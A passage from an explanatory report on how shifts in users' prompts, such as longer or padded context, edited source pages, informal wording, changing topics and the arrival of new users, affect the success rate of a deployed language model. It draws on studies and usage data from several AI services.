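Users can also surround the same question with more text. Researchers measure input length in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays between the facts and the question in short arithmetic, general-knowledge and programming problems. To check that the model could still find the facts, they separately asked it to recite them word for word. With the most text inserted, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24%.

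The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Llama still lost 48 points on a task that involves adding three numbers from a list, and Mistral-7B, another small open model, lost 30 on school mathematics. The blanks affected the larger commercial models much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 3 on programming, 1 on general knowledge and none on the addition task. Gemini 2.0 did slightly better at mathematics with the blanks than without them.

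Finally, Du and colleagues hid the filler from the two small models, so that it only increased the distance between the facts and the question. Scores still fell by 8 to 50 points at the greatest length, and they concluded that length alone does harm. But *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* challenges this use of hidden text. When models had to look up a value in its test, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered scores by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower them. Hiding text may therefore disrupt a model in a way that ordinary long inputs do not.

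*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) instead blames filler that resembles the evidence. With neutral filler, four of the five small open models it tested stayed at 97–100% accuracy up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them did so up to 32,000. When the filler consisted of statements in the same format as the one the model needed, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Across more than 126,000 trials, the share of the model's attention that went to the relevant statement explained 35–58% of the variation in errors, and length explained 2–8%. (Attention, in this sense, is the weight that a model's internal calculations give to each part of the input.)

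The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that small models can usually still locate a fact among neutral filler. Du and colleagues also found that the same models reason less well with that fact when the filler is present, which a lookup test does not measure. For users' prompts, the type of added text probably matters more than the amount. For example, the accounting assistant might handle fifty pages of unrelated company policy but confuse two nearly identical invoices.

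Irrelevant text reduces the accuracy of recent large models very little. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) added unrelated puzzles to visual puzzle prompts, lengthening them from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, but neither decline was statistically significant. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant context changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most half a percentage point. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points when it answered without reasoning first, but by no more than 0.6 with reasoning.

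As that paper's title implies, a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. If irrelevant text turns three right answers in a hundred into wrong ones and three wrong answers into right ones, the success rate stays the same, but three users now get wrong answers to questions the model used to answer correctly.

Models still do worse on tasks that require them to use a very long input. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 tokens to a million. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 5–15 points lower at a million tokens than at 128,000, while GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 5.8. The million-token tasks may also be harder for reasons other than length, so these declines are weaker evidence about the effect of length than the padding experiments are.

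Newer models have improved most clearly at looking up information. According to *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, Gemini 2.5 Flash could find a simple fact anywhere in a nearly full input, while earlier models often missed facts in the middle. OpenAI uses a harder test that hides eight similar items in a long input. When the input grew from 256,000–512,000 tokens to 512,000–1 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91.5% to 73.8%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 100% to 96.3%. So if users began to send twice as much text, the drop in performance could depend heavily on which of these two models a company had frozen.

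### Edited source passages

Users often paste a web page into a prompt and ask about it, but the page may have changed since the model was trained on an older version. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested whether such changes affect performance even when the page still contains the answer.

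Wu and colleagues took Wikipedia passages from six reading tests and collected earlier or later versions from each article's edit history. They then gave the edited passages and the original questions to eight open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The models' training data is public, so the researchers could find the version of each article that a model had learned from. A program scored how similar in meaning the two versions were, and the researchers grouped the results by this score. They left out questions that a model could answer without the passage.

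Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training version. The most extreme example is OLMo 2 7B on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. It answered 71.1% correctly when similarity to the training version was between 0.9 and 1, and 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Across the OLMo models and all the tests, accuracy fell by an average of about 6.6 points for each 0.1 drop in similarity. The average loss ranged from 8.4 points on one test of finding short answers in a text to 2.4 points on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the decline.

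A score of 12.5% is far below the 50% that a coin toss would get on yes-or-no questions, partly because Wu and colleagues had removed the questions that the model answered correctly from memory. Its unaided answers to the remaining questions were wrong, so it would score close to zero if it ignored the passage. The result therefore suggests that OLMo often answered from memory, or called the question unanswerable, when the text looked unfamiliar.

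Some of the decline could also come from edits that removed information needed to answer the questions. For the tests with short answers, Wu and colleagues checked that the correct answer still appeared in the edited passage. They couldn't do this for BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, so they inspected its passages and removed only the very short ones. They also had doctoral students answer samples from four of the tests. The students' accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity decreased, which is good evidence that most of the edited passages still contained what a careful reader needed.

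The experiment compares edits that happened naturally, so heavily edited passages may also differ from the others in subject or length. It doesn't measure how fast success falls over time, because an article may change completely in a day or hardly at all in ten years. Wu and colleagues couldn't include leading commercial models because their training data are secret. It is unknown whether those models have the same weakness, but their performance stays steady when irrelevant text is added, which gives some reason to expect a smaller one.

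### Informal wording and patients' questions

Users' questions are often less precise and complete than test questions. The bulleted lists in the experiment by Laban and colleagues are a fair test of less precise wording, because they restate formal instructions in a looser, more conversational style. One original instruction is to find the names of stores with an above-average number of products. In the reworded version, this becomes "Let's find large stores," followed by a note that size could mean the number of products.

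The strongest models' scores barely fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its whole score and GPT-4.1 kept 98%. Smaller and older models lost more. Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Haiku kept about 92%, and OLMo 2 13B kept 87%.

However, people had checked that those rewordings left out no facts. Someone who describes a symptom to a chatbot doesn't have a complete version to work from and may not know which details are important. The model may then fail because it lacks information, even if it copes well with casual language.

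*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and their follow-ups, and a language model scored each reply from 0 to 100. GPT-5's average fell from 75.2 on the initial questions to 59.0 on the first follow-ups. GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to about 9. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the second follow-up.

These declines have several causes. A follow-up is a different question from the first, and it may be harder, more personal, or dependent on a detail from an earlier message. The figures therefore estimate how average quality changes when patients keep asking questions, but not how much of the fall is due to the way patients write. Even so, these results are evidence that a more capable model can lose more points than a weaker one when users go from single questions to follow-ups.

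### Which changes cost most

How much each of these changes affects a service depends on how many users make it. The table shows the drop in the success rate on the affected requests and, using the formula for average success, the drop in the overall success rate if 30% of requests changed in that way. The drops come from different tests, so only their rough order is meaningful.

| Change in the prompt | Model | Source | Loss on those requests (points) | Overall loss (points) |
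|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler that resembles the needed fact | Small open models | *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* | about 80 | about 24 |
| Very heavily edited passage, yes-or-no questions | OLMo 2 7B | Wu and colleagues | 59 | 18 |
| Requirements spread over several messages | GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 19 | 6 |
| Requirements spread over several messages | GPT-5.6 Luna | Li and colleagues | 14 | 4 |
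| About 690,000 more tokens of unrelated puzzles | GPT-5.5 | *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* | 2 | 0.7 |
| Informal wording in a single message | GPT-4.1 | Laban and colleagues | 2 | 0.6 |
| Irrelevant context | GPT-5.5 | *The Illusion of Robustness* | at most 0.5 | at most 0.2 |

The two largest losses occurred in small models under extreme conditions, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect retrieval among similar items suggests that the first would be far smaller for a leading model. Among the changes researchers have tested on recent large models, spreading the requirements across messages lowers success the most, by a wide margin. Each message may still be short, clear and on a familiar subject, so a company that tracks only the length and topic of its users' messages could miss this change.

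## Do users' requests get harder as a model ages?

In recent years, requests have become longer on OpenRouter and harder on LMArena, but slightly simpler on Claude.ai and less work-related on ChatGPT. All four services kept adding new models, so these trends show how much people's requests can change while a model stays in use, but not how requests to a single unchanged model changed.

The services also used different stand-ins for difficulty, and most weren't trying to measure it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies' published analyses often answer the companies' own questions, and that public datasets lean towards casual use.

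### Longer and harder requests

OpenRouter passes requests from developers and other users to more than 300 models made by many companies. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records of billions of these requests from about two years, ending in November 2025. They couldn't see the text, so they used length as a stand-in for complexity. The average length of a prompt and its reply together rose from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025. Most of the growth was in the prompts, which went from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, while replies went from about 150 to 400. (These figures don't quite fit together, because a prompt can't be longer than the prompt and reply combined, but both show a large increase.)

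Programming drove the growth in prompt length. Requests about code often contain more than 20,000 tokens, while prompts on other subjects stayed about the same length after spring 2025, when OpenRouter began to label subjects. Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by November. Its share of requests was smaller, because programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. At 3.5 times the length, about 22% of requests would account for half the tokens. A company that used OpenRouter only for translation might have noticed no change in its own prompts.

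Longer prompts aren't necessarily harder. In the padding experiments, irrelevant text hardly lowered the accuracy of recent large models, and much of the added length on OpenRouter consists of codebases, documents and earlier conversation. The change in what users ask about may matter more. In Anthropic's November 2025 data, Claude was less successful at developing software than at helping people manage their personal lives, so a shift towards programming could lower a model's success rate even if prompts stayed the same length.

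LMArena measures difficulty more directly, with its criteria for hard prompts. It labelled about 20% of prompts as hard in May 2024, and 37% in data from its new interface, which it launched officially on May 27, 2025. The newer data run to July 25 and include only the first vote in each conversation. Coding made up 26% of prompts in these data, and the shares of mathematics and creative writing fell. The rise in hard prompts is probably smaller than it looks, because LMArena had switched to a labelling model that recognises more of them.

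Peter Gostev, who works at the site (now called Arena), believes the trend has continued. In his talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (AI Engineer, 2026), he said that people ask much harder questions than they used to, but he gave no measurements of difficulty. Visitors can vote that both answers are bad. In contests between the top 25 models, the share of such votes fell from 17–20% before reasoning models appeared to about 9%. On experts' software questions, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

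These votes reflect both better models, which reduce the number of bad answers, and harder questions, which increase it. If Gostev is right that the questions got harder, the models improved more than the votes suggest. An unchanged model would have faced the harder questions with no improvement to offset them.

### Simpler and more personal requests

On Claude.ai, users' requests instead became slightly easier by two measures. Anthropic's *Learning curves* report (2026) compared a million conversations from February 5 to 12, 2026, with a sample from the previous November. Claude estimated that the average schooling needed to understand a prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and that the average time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes, or roughly 1%, from 3.1 hours. By a third measure, requests became slightly harder, as Claude judged that people would be slightly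 less able to do the tasks without AI.

A decline of 0.3 years in the schooling needed would probably raise Claude's overall success rate by a fraction of a point. In November, its success rates on the tasks that needed the least schooling and on college-level tasks differed by only four points.

The purposes of the conversations changed more. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, which leaves work at about 46% in both samples. Anthropic attributes some of the decline in coursework to winter breaks. It also reports that an increase in sign-ups around February brought in more casual users. People asked more about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance.

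Within work, coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, largely through Claude Code. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API. Anthropic also estimates the value of each task from the average US wage of people who do it. Between the November and February samples, the estimated value fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour on Claude.ai, while on the API it has risen since Anthropic's first report. A reader could therefore conclude that people were bringing Claude simpler work from the Claude.ai data alone, or harder work from the API data alone. The API figures need some caution because Claude Code splits a programming job into smaller calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks.

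Personal ChatGPT accounts show a larger shift away from work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. It used language models to classify the messages by purpose and subject, but did not measure difficulty directly. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. From July 2024 to July 2025, technical help, which covers programming, calculation and data analysis, fell from 12% to around 5%. Writing fell from 36% to 24%, and requests for information rose from 14% to 24%.

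But the number of demanding requests can grow while their share shrinks. Daily messages on these accounts rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion between June 2024 and June 2025, and work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million. Technical messages must have roughly doubled, despite their smaller share. If a model had kept failing on the same proportion of them, its technical failures would also have roughly doubled, even as its overall success rate improved.

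The changing mix of requests may have made ChatGPT look better. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to judge from a user's next message whether the last reply had satisfied them. Technical help had 2.7 good exchanges for every bad one, while self-expression, which includes small talk, had more than seven. Across all subjects, the ratio rose from about three in late 2024 to more than four by July 2025. The changing mix could explain part of this rise, because technical help was shrinking as a share of requests and self-expression was growing. However, requests involving images and other media, which had the lowest ratio (1.7), also grew. OpenAI was also releasing better models, and the study doesn't separate their effect from that of the mix.

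OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other uses followed its earlier trend in the first quarter of 2026. Within work, the share of requests to create text and images declined, and more specialised tasks, such as health-related documentation, became more common. An average over all messages could therefore make requests look easier even if work requests were becoming harder. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 but leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so it probably understates technical use.

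### Weekends, tax deadlines and new releases

Some changes in requests reverse within days. Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 was the first in the series based on conversations sampled continuously rather than over seven days. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They were about as common on April 15 and dropped sharply the next day.

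On nights and weekends, tasks from better-paid occupations also make up a larger share of work requests to Claude, even when computing jobs are excluded. A weekend can therefore bring more casual requests overall and a larger share of skilled work among the work requests. An average difficulty score could hide both changes.

A swing like this can look like a lasting change if someone compares only two dates. Suppose tax questions normally make up 2% of the accounting assistant's requests, but 16% in the week of the deadline. If the assistant succeeds on 50% of tax questions and 85% of everything else, its overall success rate falls from about 84% in an ordinary week to 79% in the deadline week. A manager who compares early March with mid-April will see a five-point decline and may blame the model, even though the rate will recover by mid-May.

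Personal use on Claude.ai rose between November and February. The difference in personal use between weekdays and weekends is about twice as large as that rise, but it can't explain the rise because Anthropic's two samples each covered a whole week, starting on Thursdays twelve weeks apart. The rise could still be partly seasonal, since mid-November and early February fall at different points in the school year, and two samples aren't enough to tell how much of it would have reversed by the following November. The comparison of ChatGPT messages from June 2024 and June 2025 is more reliable in this respect because both dates fall in the same season.

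New model releases cause less regular swings in users' prompts. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 contests between models from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days. The repeats included greetings and stock questions that visitors use to test models, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". These questions became more common when a new model came out, and surged in the week of August 8, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o.

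A person can answer the strawberry question in a few seconds with hardly any schooling, but most models at the time got it wrong. A burst of such questions could lower a model's success rate even as prompts became easier by measures based on human time or schooling. Such questions could also affect older models on the site, because visitors in these contests don't choose which models answer.

A release can also have a lasting effect on what users ask for. After ChatGPT gained new image features, the share of messages about images and other media jumped in April 2025, then fell but stayed above its earlier level. It was 7.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after another new image model, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In the first weeks after such a release, usage figures alone don't show how much of the increase will last.

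### What makes requests harder or easier?

The arrival of less technical users is the best-supported explanation for easier requests. Anthropic reports that Claude's early adopters were highly technical and that its most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid occupations. On OpenRouter, programming often accounted for over 80% of the tokens going to xAI's models until late November 2025, when some consumer apps began to offer an xAI model for free. The share of role-play and other subjects then increased. Aubakirova and colleagues think an influx of non-developers probably caused this, although they infer it from the timing. On Arena, so many first-time visitors typed "hello" or something similar that Li and colleagues began to filter out repeated prompts.

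Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's shift away from work-related use came mainly from changes among people who had joined at the same time. The arrival of new users therefore doesn't fully explain the shift, and existing users must also have changed what they asked for.

Users can also take their hard requests to a better model or product. On Claude.ai, people use Opus, Anthropic's most capable class at the time, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. The gap is smaller among paying users, who can choose any class and use Opus for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. The share of conversations that use Opus rises by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 on the API for every extra $10 in the hourly wage attached to a task. Wages are an imperfect guide to difficulty, but the pattern suggests that when a stronger model is released,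 users would move some of their more demanding work to it from an older one.

The evidence on people moving between products is less direct. Anthropic says coding is moving from Claude.ai to the API, and OpenAI suspects that Codex is drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Both explanations fit the changing shares, but the published figures don't track individual users across products. The number of technical messages on ChatGPT was still growing in 2025, so their falling share doesn't show that technical users left.

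Users do leave individual models. On OpenRouter, only about 40% of people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month, and these two groups were unusually loyal. Aubakirova and colleagues propose that people stay with a model when it is the first to solve an important problem for them, while those who haven't found such a model keep trying others. If so, an ageing model could gradually lose the requests it handles badly, and its success rate would rise. This is a hypothesis, because the study had no data on whether the models succeeded.

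The evidence that people bring harder tasks as they come to trust a model is weaker. Long-standing Claude users do write prompts that require more education, but they may have differed from other users from the start. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed accounts created from October 2025 onwards. Six months after joining, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. Their use grew, but the count of task types is cumulative, so it can't fall, and more varied tasks aren't necessarily harder.

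People may also learn from newer models what AI can do, and then expect the same of an older one. Gostev says Arena's visitors now expect more, but none of these studies compares what people asked an older model before and after they used a newer one. The closest evidence comes from OpenRouter, where some users of DeepSeek's models, including R1, came back after a few months away. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest these users had tried the alternatives and found them less suitable. The records show when they returned, but not whether their requests had become more ambitious.

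The balance between these forces probably depends on what alternatives users have. Someone on Claude.ai can give a hard job to Opus or Claude Code instead of the older model. Customers of the accounting assistant have only one model, so they are more likely to keep bringing it their hard requests, unless they give up and call a human agent.

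## Do the same people ask differently, or do new people arrive?

The accounting assistant's success rate fell from 82% to 70% because hard prompts grew from 20% to 50% of all requests. Existing customers might have started asking about tax reports instead of passwords. Or they might have kept asking the same things while new customers, whose prompts were 80% hard, sent half of June's requests. The assistant would then succeed on 58% of new customers' requests and 82% of existing customers' requests, which also averages 70%.

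The right response depends on which of these happened. If newcomers account for the fall, existing customers haven't seen the assistant decline, and the company can concentrate on new accounts, perhaps with worked examples at sign-up. The fall should also stop once the mix of customers settles. If existing customers have changed, advice at sign-up comes too late for them, and new customers may well change in the same way, so the success rate could keep falling even after sign-ups stop. To find out which happened, the company needs records that link each person's requests over months.

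### The same users over six months

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had such records for Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot. They took conversations in its English-language interface from January to September 2024 and removed everyone who had used it in the first three months, so the remaining users were probably new. They drew two samples from the last six months. One contains about 1,000 random conversations a day and represents users as a whole. The other contains every conversation of 11,905 people, with about 250 for each number of active days from one to 49 and a final group of people active on 50 or more days.

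To see whether individuals changed, they compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter. For someone who used Copilot on 20 days, they compared the first five days with the last five. They left out people with fewer than four active days.

Across all users, the complexity of messages, measured by average sentence length, rose by about 50% over the six months, but it rose by only 6–10% within individual users. Conversations across all users also grew to have about 50% more messages, while people with 11 to 25 active days sent fewer messages per conversation over time.

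The kinds of requests people made followed the same pattern. Simple look-ups fell from 62.4% of requests in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, and requests to find a website fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. More complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. But people with ten active days or fewer showed no significant change in any kind of request, and the changes among heavier users were mostly small and sometimes went against the overall trend.

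If individuals barely changed, different people must have joined. Hicke and Tomlinson checked this by grouping people who were active on only one to four days by when they first appeared. These people had little time to develop new habits, yet later arrivals differed from earlier ones in much the same way as September's population differed from April's.

This check matters because the population sample excluded everyone from before April, so it began with only newcomers and gradually accumulated regulars. That alone could have pushed the average towards regulars' habits. Comparing only brief users avoids most of this problem, but a person who joined in the last days of September still counts as a brief user even if they later became a regular.

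The contrast between 1.5 times and 6–10% also overstates the difference somewhat. The larger figure comes from comparing the start of the period with the end, while the smaller one comes from comparing quarterly averages, which flattens any trend. Hicke and Tomlinson put the population's changes at about three times those within users. A person's first and last quarters may be only weeks apart, which leaves less time to change. And if some people moved on to harder requests while others moved to easier ones, the average would show neither change.

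Differences between people were larger still, about ten times the size of the changes in each person's use over time. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations for people with ten active days or fewer, and 8.9% for those with 26 or more. People who became heavy users already differed from others in their first conversations, so they hadn't simply learned to ask for more. If anything, people narrowed their use, trying 10–30% fewer kinds of request and subject in the last quarter than in the first.

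ChatGPT's shift away from work came mainly from changes within groups of users who had joined at the same time, although a group's average can also change because some members leave. New users don't always change the mix of requests in the same way. Copilot's newcomers in 2024 brought more complex requests than earlier users, while Claude's in early 2026 brought more casual ones.

The Copilot study's evidence on success is much weaker. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, judged whether each conversation completed the user's task, and by its labels individuals improved by 0–2%. To check the labels, Hicke and Tomlinson themselves graded 300 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. They gave the same grade in 62% of cases, compared with about 49% expected by chance given each person's mix of grades. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect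 agreement, was 0.25.) The model's grades matched one researcher's in 52% of the conversations and the other's in 39%.

Those figures are low partly because the sample contained equal numbers of conversations that the model had labeled completed, partly completed and not completed, while in ordinary traffic it labels most conversations completed. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the model would match their grades on 72% and 81% of WildChat as a whole. In more than half of their disagreements, one of them had chosen "completed" and the other "not completed", mostly for conversations with no real task, such as one where the user typed only "Hi". They therefore treat the label as a sign of how concrete the request was. The results on sentence length don't depend on the label.

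### Who is in WildChat?

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat and found that its users are far from typical. Among WildChat users with ten active days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations, nearly three times its share on Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6%, against 3.5% on Copilot. WildChat's overall mix of subjects and purposes is most similar to that of Copilot's heaviest users.

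About 39% of WildChat consists of requests whose first 500 characters appear in at least 100 conversations, which suggests that software sent them. The most common of these templates sets up a chatbot character for a gaming group and accounts for about 200,000 conversations, or 6% of the total. Most of the largest templates arrived in bursts after September 2024. Anyone who compares WildChat's prompts from before and after such a burst could mistake the output of one script for a change in what people want.

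Hicke and Tomlinson therefore used only the data from before that September, and found that removing the remaining templates did not significantly change the trends. Tracking individuals in WildChat is harder because it identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address. Somebody who switches from a laptop to a phone can look like two people, and colleagues who share an office connection can look like one.

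Much research on users' prompts depends on WildChat, including Seegmiller and Preum's experiments on how models perform on later prompts. They found that later prompts in WildChat tended to be longer and more structured, with explicit instructions about format, and that heavy users often reused templates. That trend may not hold for the general public, given who uses WildChat.

### Changes in wording

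People can keep asking for the same kinds of things but change how they ask. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 211,414 opening requests from WildChat, made between April 2023 and May 2024. They used language models to help separate each request into the instruction, any context, any role the model should play, and the general phrasing around these parts, such as "could you please". Context includes background details and any text the user wants the model to work on.

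They then compared the first and twentieth requests of long-term users, defined as people with at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. Most first requests contained only one or two instructions. Many more of the twentieth requests included context. A customer of the accounting assistant might begin with "write a payment reminder" and later paste in the unpaid invoice and the client's last email.

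New arrivals can't explain this change, because the early and late requests came from the same group of users. But long-term users made up only about 11% of the people in the data, and some of them may have added context because they had moved on to tasks that need it, such as editing a draft. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra context led to better answers. The finding doesn't contradict the Copilot results, because Hicke and Tomlinson didn't measure context separately.

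While people added context, their phrasing became more repetitive. Zhu and colleagues compared each request with the same person's previous one and found that the difference in phrasing shrank as people gained experience. This decline disappeared when they shuffled each person's requests into random order, so it reflects the order in which people wrote them.

In a follow-up, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), the same researchers measured how quickly these habits form. They counted how many kinds of instruction and phrasing each long-term user had tried. According to their fitted curves, the average person has tried about four kinds of instruction and two kinds of phrasing after five conversations, and about 14 kinds of instruction and 3.5 kinds of phrasing after 20. People keep trying new kinds of instruction, but they mostly settle on their phrasing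 within three to five conversations.

People develop different prompting habits, and their early choices last. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 such words and phrases, people who used one early were between 5.7 and 49 times as likely to use it later. This could reflect existing traits rather than habits formed in the first few conversations, since polite people would say "please" both early and late. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences between users, but it can't fully separate these two explanations.

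Users' phrasing can become less consistent when the model changes. Zhu and colleagues identified 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when WildChat began to offer it. Their phrasing had become steady, but after the switch it varied about as much as a new user's. People who stay with an unchanged model lack this reason to experiment, unless they encounter a newer model elsewhere.

The general public may be saying less in their prompts. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users chose to share publicly. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. For example, a user might write just "to English" instead of "translate this to English". More people also pasted in text or code with no instruction.

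Part of the change comes from later messages in a conversation, which can rely on earlier ones and made up a larger share of the 2025 sample. But when Šekrst and Karlić looked only at opening prompts, the share that named the action still fell, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Language models labelled the prompts first, and the researchers then checked every label but didn't calculate how often they agreed with each other.

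This trend can occur even though requests gained context in the work on WildChat, because a user who pastes in an essay and writes nothing else supplies more context and less instruction. The two studies also concern different people. In a preliminary sample of prompts from an online forum for ChatGPT enthusiasts, Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite of their main result, and they expect that technical users are writing longer and more explicit prompts.

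Šekrst and Karlić's comparison can't show whether anyone changed their habits, because ChatGPT gained many users between 2023 and 2025 and, as they acknowledge, the new users may write differently. Terse wording also doesn't necessarily make a model less successful. In experiments by Laban's team, strong models performed almost as well when a request became more casual but kept all its information. "To English" is enough if the user has already supplied the text, but if someone pastes in a contract with no instruction, it's unclear whether they want a summary, a translation or a list of risks.

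### Do experienced users get better results?

Anthropic has compared Claude's users by tenure, which is the time since they signed up. In data from February 2026, Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations more often than newer users, by about 5 percentage points. (The report's summary gives the difference as 10%, which is a relative figure.)

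Experienced users might do better only because they bring different tasks. Anthropic therefore compared experienced and newer users within the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. When it also controlled for model, language, country and whether the conversation was for work, the gap was about 4 points.

Experienced users also bring more demanding work. The schooling needed to understand a prompt rises by almost a year for every year since the user signed up. The tasks with the longest-standing users include AI research and revising manuscripts, while those with the newest include writing haikus and checking sports scores. Experienced users still succeed more often, even though one would expect more demanding work to lower their success, since Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take a person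 longer.

Comparing users within the same kind of task, however, narrowed the gap from 5 points to 3. If experienced users' tasks were harder for Claude, the gap should have widened. On balance, these users seem to choose kinds of task that Claude handles well, even if the tasks need more education. The gap's rise back to 4 points suggests that other features of their use reduce their advantage. One may be purpose, because experienced users use Claude less for personal matters, which it handles better than programming.

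Claude again graded its own conversations. If experienced users state their goals more clearly, Claude may be more likely to label their conversations successful, much as GPT-4o-mini's labels for Copilot partly reflected how concrete the task was. Some of the experienced users' advantage could therefore come from the grading.

Even taken at face value, a gap of this size can't cause a large drop in a service's average success rate. If experienced users' share of conversations fell from 60% to 40%, a 5-point gap would lower overall success by one point. Newcomers could account for the accounting assistant's 12-point fall only if the gap between them and existing customers were far larger than the one among Claude's users.

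### Learning, early adopters and survivors

These users may have learned with experience to get more out of Claude. But people who sign up early may be more technical than those who come later, in which case they would have done better from their first day. Or people who got poor results from Claude may have left, so only satisfied users remain to be counted after six months.

A gap of this size can appear without anyone improving if dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 people join and all send the same number of requests. Claude succeeds on 80% of requests from half of them and 60% from the other half, for an average of 70%. Six months later, 40 of the first group and 20 of the second remain, and the average is now about 73%.

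Anthropic acknowledges all three possibilities. Its controls make it unlikely that the gap comes only from a different choice of tasks, but two people with the same task can still differ in skill, patience or expertise. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic used tenure as a rough measure of enthusiasm because tenure separates early adopters from late ones (Anthropic, 2026).

Data from a single week can't distinguish between the explanations, because on any one date the people who have been users longest are also the ones who joined earliest. Records that follow people from their first day, including those who leave, could do so. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause and people bring comparable tasks.

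| Explanation | One person's success over time | Early and late joiners, both in their first month | First-month success of people who stay and people who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Rises | The same | The same |
| Early adopters differ | Stays flat | Higher for early joiners | The same |
| Dissatisfied users leave | Stays flat | The same | Higher for those who stay |

This test is easier when the model doesn't change. If a service keeps upgrading its model, a person's success may rise because the model improved, which looks the same as the person learning. Freezing the model rules out that explanation, but seasonal changes in what people ask for could still account for the rise.

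The evidence gives some support to each explanation. Copilot's heavy users differed from light users at the outset, and individuals' task completion barely rose. This suggests that the type of person matters more than practice, to the extent that those labels can be trusted. In WildChat, people whose phrasing varied more in their first five conversations kept using the service longer, so the people who stay are unusual from the start. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether these people also got better answers.

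Some evidence suggests that the same people learn to ask differently. WildChat's long-term users came to supply more context, and people can get better results by adapting their prompts. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, an experiment with 3,750 participants, changes in how people wrote their prompts accounted for about half of the improvement from a better model on a task with a fixed, unambiguous goal. Unlike everyday users of an unchanged model, however, those participants were adapting to an upgrade and had a clear target.

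If phrasing settles within about five conversations, any learning that continues for months is probably about which tasks to bring and what information to include. A company could test this by giving a random half of its new customers guidance on both and comparing the two halves' success six months later. It would have to count the requests of customers who left in the meantime, because otherwise guidance that only drove away struggling customers would look like a success.

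## How can a shift in incoming prompts be detected?

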